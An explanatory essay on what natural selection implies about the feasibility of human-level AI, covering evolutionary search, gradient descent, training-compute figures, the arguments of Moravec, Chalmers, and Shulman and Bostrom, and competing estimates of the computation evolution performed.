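# What evolution can and cannot tell us about the feasibility of building general artificial intelligence

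## Natural selection as a search, and how computation is counted

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) is that, because natural selection produced human intelligence, engineers can feasibly build human-level AI. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The argument gets its force from the fact that natural selection led from single cells to animals that do mathematics without any plan or foresight. Proponents conclude that people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, and with less trouble.

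Some researchers have estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in the history of life performed, and they treat the total as an upper limit on how much computation building human-level AI could take. To judge either version of the argument, a reader needs a basic understanding of what sort of search natural selection is, how researchers count computation, and how much we can conclude from an upper limit.

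### The search

Natural selection happens when individuals vary, the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit it. Variants that leave more offspring then become more common. A mutation that makes an animal's brain slightly larger, for example, also makes the animal need more food, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. So even if the mutation makes the animal cleverer, it spreads only if the larger brain increases the number of surviving offspring by more than the need for extra food reduces it.

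Biologists often describe this as a search through the space of possible genomes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of them one of four, and the number of possible sequences of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. No process could go through them one by one. "Search" is a figure of speech here, since nobody is looking for anything and there is no finish line. It is a useful one all the same, because programmers can write down the same loop and run it. They call such a program an evolutionary algorithm, and a complete one fits in five lines:

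```
parent = a random string of 100 ones and zeros
repeat until parent is all ones:
    child = copy of parent, flipping each digit with probability 1/100
    if child has at least as many ones as parent:
        parent = child
```

The third line supplies both inheritance and variation, because the child is a copy of its parent with, on average, one digit flipped. The fourth line does the scoring, using a test that programmers call the fitness function (here, the number of ones). The five-line program needs a little over a thousand attempts, whereas guessing whole strings at random would take about 2^100 on average, or roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros.

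Nearly all of that gain comes from partial credit. A string with 61 ones scores higher than a string with 60, so the program keeps each small improvement while it searches for the next. If the fitness function instead gave one point to the all-ones string and zero to every other string, the program would do no better than guessing. Much of the later dispute depends on whether partial credit was available all the way from worms to people, or whether some stretches of the route were closer to guessing.

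Practical evolutionary algorithms are more elaborate than this one. Most keep a population of candidates, often hundreds, and genetic algorithms also combine parts of two parents, as sexual reproduction does. Unlike natural selection, every evolutionary algorithm needs someone to write its fitness function.

### The timetable

The search that produced people took a very long time, and for most of that time no organism had a brain. The dates here are rounded, and the older ones are rough estimates.

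| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | at least 3.5 billion years ago, possibly more than 4 billion |
| First nervous systems | about 600 million years ago |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | between 550 and 600 million years ago |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lineages | 6 to 7 million years ago |
| Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) | about 300,000 years ago |

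Early animals had soft bodies and left few fossils, so researchers date the first nervous systems and the shared ancestor of humans and octopuses partly by counting the genetic differences between living species. Different versions of that method disagree by tens of millions of years or more. Researchers are more certain of the order of events than of the dates. The shared ancestor was probably a small worm-like creature that had nerve cells but nothing like the large brains that the two lineages later evolved separately.

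Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, after more than four-fifths of the history of life had passed. A researcher who counts only the computation in nervous systems leaves out everything before then. The human and chimpanzee lineages split in the last 1% or so of the period that remains.

### Training by gradient descent

Engineers do not, as a rule, evolve today's leading AI systems. They train them by gradient descent, which is a search of another sort.

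A neural network is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The biggest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a computer runs the network on some examples and measures how wrong the output is; engineers call that measure the loss. The computer then works out, for every parameter separately, how much the loss would rise or fall if that one parameter went up slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then takes a small step downhill:

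new value = old value − (step size × slope)

The computer repeats this with fresh examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

Testing a child in the five-line program yields a single score for the whole string, without showing which digit lowered it. One round of gradient descent yields a slope for every parameter and takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once. This advantage grows with the size of the network. With *N* parameters, a small random change moves the network only about 1/√*N* as far in the steepest downhill direction as a gradient step of the same length, which is about a millionth as far for a trillion parameters.

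That does not measure how far engineers outpace natural selection, because selection acts on a genome rather than setting each connection in a brain. The genome, a few billion letters long, directs the growth of a brain with something like 100 trillion connections, which the animal's experience then adjusts during its life. Gradient descent sets the connections directly. Unlike evolution, it also needs a loss with a slope that a computer can calculate. The number of surviving offspring is a good score for an evolutionary search, but it gives gradient descent very little information about how to adjust the connections.

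### Counting operations

A common unit, the FLOP, lets us compare searches as different as these. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP counts total operations, and FLOP/s counts operations per second. Older papers write FLOPS for operations per second, which has confused many readers.

The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^15, which is a 1 followed by 15 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^18 is three orders of magnitude above 10^15, or a thousand times as much. Charts of AI's growth usually also use powers of ten. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, for example, plots the record for the largest AI model on an axis where each step up is a tenfold increase, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. The notation can mislead, because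 10^27 looks only slightly larger than 10^26 but is ten times as large.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. When a developer publishes the size of a language model and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token in gradient descent. Running the network forward takes one multiplication and one addition, and computing the slopes takes about four more operations. Google trained its 2022 model PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

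Developers have since become secretive about both numbers, so outsiders have to infer training compute from other evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, attaches a confidence label to each of its estimates. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, based on comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labels "Speculative" because it rests largely on comparisons with other models. Errors of a factor of two or three are therefore normal in these estimates. Errors of that size matter a lot when ranking companies, but they are negligible compared with the uncertainty in evolutionary totals, which runs to several orders of magnitude.

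The largest known training run as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard for this work in 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, a fairly typical rate, one H100 would take about 40,000 years to do the same amount of arithmetic.

If the Grok 4 figure is still the record, it will not be for long. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or about tenfold every 17 months. The first model it estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

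GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a likely candidate for a larger run. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). Nvidia rates chips of that generation at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of their peak for three months would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. This total is a guess, because the length of the run is a guess. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI says that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs of an older generation.

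These figures leave out the experiments and failed attempts that came before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that "training compute" usually means the final run alone. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in its whole development. A total for evolution, by contrast, includes all the animals that left no descendants and all the lineages that never led to intelligent animals. A fair comparison would therefore add the experiments to the AI total, perhaps including those of the whole research field. That would raise the AI figure, though nobody thinks it would raise it nearly enough to close the gap.

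### Possible, feasible, and by when

People who cite evolution in debates about AI may be defending any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

- Human-level AI is physically possible.
- Human-level AI is feasible with resources that people will actually have.
- Human-level AI will arrive by a certain date.

For example, the Sun proves that fusing hydrogen releases usable energy, but not that anyone can build a fusion power station. The Sun has 330,000 times the mass of Earth, so its gravity holds the fuel together, and engineers have to find some other way to do that. The Sun is even less useful for working out the year in which the first station will open.

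For AI, the brain is the counterpart of the Sun. Its existence comes close to settling the first claim, because it is a physical object that does everything human thinking requires. A sceptic who still rejects that claim has to hold, as some philosophers do, that thought depends on something in living tissue that no machine could reproduce. The argument from evolution bears on the second claim. How brains came about is irrelevant to the first, but if a blind process found them, perhaps they are not so hard to find.

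The third claim also requires an estimate of how much computation is needed, and forecasts of how fast computation will get cheaper, how fast algorithms will improve and how much anyone will be willing to spend. Someone can therefore accept the first two claims and, without contradiction, expect to wait two hundred years for human-level AI. A forecast date can also pass without human-level AI and leave the case for feasibility largely unchanged.

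The last idea is the upper bound, a figure that the true value should not exceed. We can't infer from it how far below it the true value lies. This makes it different from a best estimate, which could be too high or too low. Suppose a man wanders through a maze at random and comes out after six hours. The route he walked exists, so the quickest way out takes six hours at most, but it might take ten minutes. Using six hours as an estimate of the quickest route would be a mistake, and people make the same mistake when they treat evolution's total computation as the amount we should expect human-level AI to require.

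The man got out of the maze in six hours, so the quickest route takes at most six hours, but the next person to wander in at random could take much longer. If a million people went in and only he came out, he was extraordinarily lucky, and a newcomer without a map should expect to do far worse.

Engineers have no record of which mutations, in which order, led to the human brain, but in principle they could repeat the search. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP in total, about 14 orders of magnitude more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. She used this total as a soft upper bound on the compute needed for training. The bound could be too low for at least two reasons. A rerun might need computation that the total leaves out, or the original search might have succeeded by a fluke.

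## The argument, premise by premise

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then working on computer vision at Stanford University, gave an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He began with animals he thought clever, including crows, dolphins and elephants. An octopus, whose brain evolved separately from ours, could work out how to pull the cork from a bowl and get at the lobster inside. Natural selection had produced these abilities from inanimate matter in about two billion years (nearer four, on current dates) by trying large numbers of possibilities and keeping the best. Moravec argued that human culture also works by trial and error, but moves orders of magnitude faster because people can predict some results in advance and pass ideas to each other. The animals should therefore give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Birds,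 bats and insects had similarly shown that flight was possible long before people managed it.

The "raw power" of the title is computing power. He estimated that computers were then about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and he thought this was distorting the whole field. Researchers were looking for clever shortcuts because their computers were too slow for the obvious methods. He wrote that a flying machine with a weak engine is extremely hard to design, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can then learn aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes that work.

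In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote two months later and revised in 1978, Moravec softened "in short order" to a time span like that of other technological achievements. He also strengthened the argument with a general rule that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature, so anything that has evolved can't be impossibly hard to design. The rule is false if it refers to the technology of 1978, since nobody then could build a bacterium from raw chemicals, and bacteria had existed for billions of years. It may well be true of what engineers could do eventually, but that gives no reason to be confident that they will succeed in any particular century.

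John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the Stanford laboratory, objected within three weeks of the first essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would lead to human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He suspected that existing computers would be enough with the right program. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection two decades later in Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about one of Moravec's later papers. Hanson pointed out that if a field is short of knowledge, there is no particular reason for its progress to keep pace with the available computing power.

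In 1976, Moravec thought electronics could close the millionfold gap in ten years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he again estimated that personal computers were a million times less powerful than the brain. Computers had improved enormously, but his estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen about a hundredfold, to 100 trillion instructions per second. A single H100 chip now exceeds that figure, if we count each arithmetic operation as an instruction. The leading AI systems run on chips like it. But they also depend on ideas that nobody had in 1976, such as the transformer, a network design from 2017, so McCarthy's doubt was reasonable.

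Moravec's 2000 article also makes a bolder argument from evolution. He argued that building robots step by step "demands no great theories or insights", because natural intelligence evolved through a chain of animals that each survived on their own merits. Robots could do the same if each generation was useful enough to sell. The largest nervous systems, he wrote, had grown about as much in every hundred million years as the memory of large computers had grown in every decade, so people seemed to be "re-evolving mind (in a fashion)" ten million times faster. But he was comparing neurons with bits of memory, and he admitted that his way of matching them was arbitrary. On that scale, the human brain's 100 billion neurons correspond to about 12 gigabytes, which a good phone now has. The calculation shows how fast the hardware grew, but very little about how fast people were learning what to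 do with it.

### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a form short enough to test. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive before long, unless something stops people from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, a much weaker claim than Moravec's "in short order". He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Unlike Moravec, he thought the obstacle was software rather than hardware.

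His reason for premise 2 is the familiar one that people have the foresight evolution lacked. He saw that a critic could reply that evolution had supernatural help, followed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or had an enormous amount of luck. To meet these objections, he inserted the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises. This makes premise 2 easier to accept, and most of the objectors then have to attack premise 1 instead.

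The revision makes the argument tidier, but "nonmiraculously" now excludes both divine intervention, which most scientists reject anyway, and extraordinary luck. A biologist who thinks that Earth was the one living planet in a trillion to produce intelligence believes in no miracles and accepts everything in the textbooks about human evolution. She still has to deny premise 1 of the revised version, so that premise is more controversial than it looks.

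### What a denier of possibility must hold

Brains exist, so anyone who says engineers could never build something that does what they do has to hold either that the brain isn't a mechanism or that it relies on an ingredient engineers can't supply.

Fewer philosophers hold one of these views than the long history of objections to AI might suggest. Chalmers reviewed the best-known objections. Roger Penrose argued that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill isn't based on following rules about symbols. Both could still allow that the brain is a mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes, even if it wasn't a computer in the ordinary sense. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine might copy human behaviour and still lack a mind. They may be right, but whether an AI is human-level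 depends on which cognitive tasks it can do, so their objection doesn't apply.

The same reply works against the claim that thinking needs living tissue. To block human-level AI, the tissue would have to affect what a person can do in a way that no substitute could. Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways that nobody can imitate. He found little evidence for it but didn't consider the matter entirely settled.

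Chalmers also argued for human-level AI without relying on evolution. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it in detail, and that a good enough simulation would behave like a person. After 26 articles appeared in response to his paper, he decided in *The Singularity: A Reply* to make the simulation argument the main one and give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role".

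Chalmers gave two reasons for the demotion. The first was an objection from the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who had suggested that evolution might depend on more complexity than anyone could reproduce. Chalmers answered that engineers needn't repeat the whole history of life, since any process similar enough to produce an intelligent system would do, but he conceded that he had no conclusive argument. The second reason was the problem of luck, which two other commentators had pressed.

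### Two versions with two premises in common

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguish two arguments from evolution to the feasibility of AI. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success suggests the design problem isn't too hard, so engineers will solve it by some method or other. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific, namely that computers will become fast enough to run evolution's search again.

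| Premise | Used in | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both versions | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
| 2 | both versions | If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. |
| 3a | problem difficulty | If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers. |
| 4a | problem difficulty | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. |
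| 3b | evolutionary algorithms | Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, as much search as evolution did. |

Premise 1 now contains only the historical fact, with no clause about miracles. The question of luck is now in premise 2, where it is easier to see.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the technical term "non-hard" by contrasting two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path connects them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Even in the first scenario, where evolving intelligence is non-hard, the search might take hundreds of millions of years and a world full of animals.

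Many possibilities also lie between the two scenarios. Suppose that one living planet in a million produces human-level intelligence. An engineer rerunning Earth's history would then need about a million runs on average, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation required. That would weaken premise 3b but fall far short of ruling it out. Evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, because any creature able to ask whether evolution produces intelligence will find that it did so on its own planet.

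### From evolution's difficulty to ours

Premise 3a compares natural selection with human engineering, two ways of searching for designs that have different strengths. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Natural selection has huge populations and plenty of time, but it has to improve fitness through small changes to what already exists. People have much less time, but they can plan, use theory and go straight to a design that is very different from existing ones.

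The examples are true, but they don't test premise 3a. That premise would fail if evolution had found things that engineers can't match, and fission doesn't show whether such things exist. The bacterium and a skeleton that mends its own fractures are better tests.

The early history of AI also suggests that evolution's difficulties carry over to engineers. Moravec observed in 1978 that programs could do algebra and calculus better than most people trained in them, but no one had managed to make programs see, hear or use common sense. In a 2000 article, he attributed this to our ancestors having spent hundreds of millions of years competing to perceive the world and move around in it, whereas long calculation is a recent skill for which the brain is badly built. For decades, the abilities that had taken evolution the longest were roughly the ones engineers found hardest. This pattern doesn't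 show that engineers overcome those difficulties any faster than evolution did.

That requires evidence about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this evidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Accepting premise 3a only because we already expect AI researchers to succeed would make the argument circular.

Too much optimism about engineers also makes the argument's evolutionary premise unnecessary, or "otiose", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. If AI researchers are so inventive that they would soon solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution, it doesn't matter whether intelligence was one of those problems.

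Evolution can at best give us an upper limit on how hard it is to build general intelligence. To judge whether we can build it, we also need separate evidence of what human engineers can do. If they could solve any problem, however hard, the limit would make no difference. If they have never solved even much easier problems, it is little reason for optimism. If they have a record of solving problems harder than the limit, it is enough to show that they can build general intelligence.

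In 2010, AI's record was poor. Chalmers acknowledged that every approach had proved surprisingly difficult and that a long series of optimistic predictions had ended in disappointment. The record is much better in 2026, now that trained systems write working software and solve research problems in mathematics. This progress is the kind of independent evidence required to support premise 3a. It is also direct evidence that engineers can build human-level AI, so the evolutionary argument becomes less necessary as such evidence accumulates.

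Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4a, that if something is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. The premise is reasonable if "before too long" means a century or two and nobody stops the work. A ten-year timeline would require a much stronger assumption than that the work is "not extremely difficult".

### How good is the comparison with flight?

The outside evidence that people cite most often is the success of aviation. Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* is the best attempt to test it. The essay starts from a guess that the key variable for flight was an engine's power relative to its weight. In data collected on historical engines, this ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. On this view, the Wright brothers' ingenuity determined who flew first but had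 little effect on which decade it happened in.

If computing power is the key variable for AI, human-level AI might similarly arrive soon after computers can train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. The essay calls this weak evidence, which seems right, because it rests on one invention and an incomplete set of engines. People who argue for AI also choose flight as the example because it worked, and don't mention the bacterium, which nobody has built from scratch. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks for a broader study of attempts to build things with an obvious counterpart in nature, which would be a much better guide than flight alone.

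The essay is more convincing on why the brain's complexity is a poor reason for pessimism about AI. Evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would suit an engineer. A brain ten times larger would need about ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so selection favours clever modules and instincts that keep the brain small, whereas an engineer can just build a larger network. Aeroplanes are useful even though they use energy far less efficiently than birds do. A sceptic who points to something the brain has and AI lacks must therefore also show that AI needs it and that engineers are unlikely to supply it soon.

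The early aviators who copied birds most closely did badly. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes the many ornithopters, machines designed to fly by flapping their wings, most of which did not fly. The successful designers didn't use feathers or flapping, although Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, studied the curved wings of storks.

What they had instead was a goal they could measure and a rough theory of lift. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, and for how long. The Wright brothers also worked with a formula:

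lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here *k* is a constant for air, and the lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the wind. In 1901 the Wrights measured the coefficient for dozens of small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. Their experiments convinced them that the accepted value of *k* was about 50% too high. They could then estimate how much a wing would carry before they built it. Physicists were still working out why the formula held, so Moravec was right that much of the theory came after the first aeroplanes. But the Wrights didn't fly by attaching a huge engine to a badly shaped wing. A stronger engine makes it easier to find a design that flies, but doesn't remove the need to search for one.

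AI researchers have a counterpart to only part of this. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is a precise goal, and they can predict fairly well how far it will fall as training compute grows. But they have no formula for predicting from the loss whether a system could run a company or have an original scientific idea, and people disagree about which tests would show that a system had reached the human level. Flight is also a narrower ability than intelligence, and it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence has appeared once. The comparison is a good reason not to demand that AI resemble a brain, but only a weak reason to think that enough computing power will by itself produce general AI.

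### Running the search again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms seems to avoid the dispute about engineers, because premise 3b requires only fast computers. Even if people don't understand intelligence, the search will find it, as evolution did.

Engineers would still have to write the fitness function and provide an environment for the candidates to live in, both of which existed in nature without anyone designing them. They would also need enough computing power, and even the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range for a one-year rerun of evolution was about 15 orders of magnitude beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time. Faster hardware alone was not going to close that gap soon, so engineers would need to make the search far more efficient than the original. Whether they can do so depends, again, on how clever they are, so premise 3b needs some of the same outside evidence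 as premise 3a.

Both versions of the argument depend on facts about evolution's search. We need to know how much computation evolution used, and how much of it engineers could skip, to assess premise 3b. How much they could skip also matters for premise 3a, because anything engineers can skip makes their problem easier than evolution's. Both versions fail at premise 2 if the search succeeded on Earth only by extraordinary luck.

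## How much computation evolution used

Nobody has measured how much computation evolution did. Each estimate multiplies a few large and uncertain numbers, so an error in any of them changes the total by the same factor. Published estimates differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, and two sets of figures don't seem to follow from their own inputs.

### Counting worms

The figure of 10^41 FLOP comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the report asks how much computation it would take to train. For evolution's total, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

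10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra counted the time from the first neurons to the present. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago according to TimeTree, an online database of such splits. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down to 10^16.

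The animals are nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil and water almost everywhere. An essay on wild animal numbers estimates that the world has between 10^20 and 10^22 of them, and Cotra used the middle of that range. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so 10^4 FLOP/s is slightly more than one operation per second for each synapse. Her central estimate for a human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, is between one and ten operations per second for each synapse.

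Nematodes can stand for all of animal life in this estimate because there are so many of them that they dominate the sum. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25. There were far fewer people for almost all of the past, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had lived for 30 years, their brains would have performed about 10^35 FLOP altogether, a millionth of Cotra's total.

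The total is a product, so it changes in proportion to each input. The range for the number of nematodes moves it between 10^40 and 10^42. Using a billion years instead of 10^16 seconds triples it. Cotra's inputs are inconsistent. She describes the period as about a billion years in one place, and a few pages later she puts the combined rate at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. These two changes cancel, so the answer is 10^41 either way.

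The FLOP/s per animal matters much more than the number of worms. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that published estimates for the human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the figure for a worm scales in proportion, Cotra's total could be anywhere from 10^38 to nearly 10^48. Better worm counts would do little to narrow that range, because the disagreement is about how much computation to attribute to each synapse.

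Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other in the report, and she gave it a spread of several orders of magnitude. She saw reasons the total might be too low, such as the evolution of the cells that came before true neurons. She also thought engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, which would justify a lower number. She left the number unchanged and called this "an easy fudge".

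### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom instead asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. A 1952 estimate puts the number of insects in the world at 10^19. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, so if every insect had that many, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They raised the total to 10^25 to account for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and all other animals. Here too, humans add little to the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

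A computer that replays a billion years of evolution in one year has to run a billion times faster than life did. It therefore needs 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the FLOP/s it takes to simulate one neuron in real time. The FLOP/s per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The last column multiplies the required speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.2 × 10^7, to get a total we can compare with Cotra's.

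| How the computer models a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a group, with little detail | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

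Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but only the upper end matches their inputs. Their lowest estimate for simulating a neuron is two to three orders of magnitude below the simple model's 1,000 FLOP/s. That is at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, so the range should start at 10^34. Starting at 10^31 would require a neuron to need only 0.001 FLOP/s. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice.

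The correction makes their conclusion stronger. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOP/s, so it fell short by at least 18 orders of magnitude, not 15. They estimated that ordinary computers gained an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing a gap of 15 orders of magnitude would take about a century, and closing a gap of 18 would take about 120 years.

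The low end of the corrected range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, is close to Cotra's total, but this is partly luck. A *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, about 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom counted. But she assumes 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, or about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, which is more than the least computationally demanding of their models uses.

The comparison also shows that Cotra left out insects. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses. At one operation per synapse per second, 10^19 fruit flies would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, fifty times as much as all the nematodes in her estimate. This overstates insects' contribution, because many of the smaller ones may have only a few thousand neurons and insects have existed for only about 400 million years. Including them would still raise her total, even if only by a factor of a few.

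### Counting sunlight

Another approach is to estimate how much computation the Earth's energy could have powered, without considering the animals. The researcher Ege Erdil took this approach in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, where he wanted a total "sufficiently big to be safe" and settled on about 10^45 FLOP.

He began with Landauer's limit, a law of physics about the cost of erasing information. Whenever a computer erases one bit, it must give off at least this much heat:

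minimum energy per bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Space is at about 3 K, which gives 3 × 10^-23 joules per erasure. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, enough for at most about 10^47 erasures.

Life does nothing like that much computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt list the deductions that Erdil made:

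- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, so each erasure costs a hundred times more (two orders of magnitude).
- A single FLOP takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit requires (four to five).
- Most of the sunlight plays no part in evolution (two to three).

Together the deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil deducted 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Given his ranges, the billion-year total could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46.

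Most of these deductions are guesses, but two of them can be checked against the human brain, which runs on 15 to 20 watts according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks what's the benefit of a brain*. At 20 watts and Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, each operation uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, which is about 7 million times Landauer's limit at body temperature, or nearly seven orders of magnitude above it. Erdil's deductions for erasures per FLOP and for inefficiency total six to eight orders of magnitude, which is consistent with this estimate.

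One commenter on Erdil's post objected that describing brains as far from the limit is misleading, because a synapse does much more than flip a single bit and any real computer spends most of its energy moving signals along its wiring. The objection may well be right, but it hardly affects the total, because the brain uses that energy whether or not a better design could avoid it.

Ahuja and Schmidt, who worked on their draft part-time for two months in 2023, tried to tighten the estimate. They dropped Landauer's limit and asked how many operations the sunlight would pay for at the efficiency of a human being. A typical joule of sunlight does far less computing than a joule in a person, so the answer should still be an upper bound. Their accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, gives the formula:

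FLOP = energy in the system ÷ energy cost of one FLOP

They calculated the energy required in two ways, from the brain's power use and from the calories a whole person eats. The first gave an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP and the second 2 × 10^40, both slightly below Cotra's total. They concluded that this narrowed the estimate.

These figures are far too small. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 5 × 10^33 joules over a billion years. At 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, that is enough energy for about 3 × 10^47 FLOP, millions of times more than either bound.

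The likely cause is that the calculation measured time in years instead of seconds. A watt is a joule per second, so the calculation should multiply the power of sunlight by the number of seconds in a billion years. Multiplying 1.734 × 10^17 watts of sunlight by 10^9, the number of years, and by 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, then dividing by 20 watts, gives 6.07 × 10^40, the exact figure in their results for the brain method. Replacing the 20 watts with about 73 watts, equivalent to a diet of 1,500 kilocalories a day, gives their figure for the calorie method, 1.67 × 10^40. If that is what happened, both bounds are about 32 million times too low, and the corrected values are 2 × 10^48 FLOP for the brain method and 5 × 10^47 FLOP for the calorie method.

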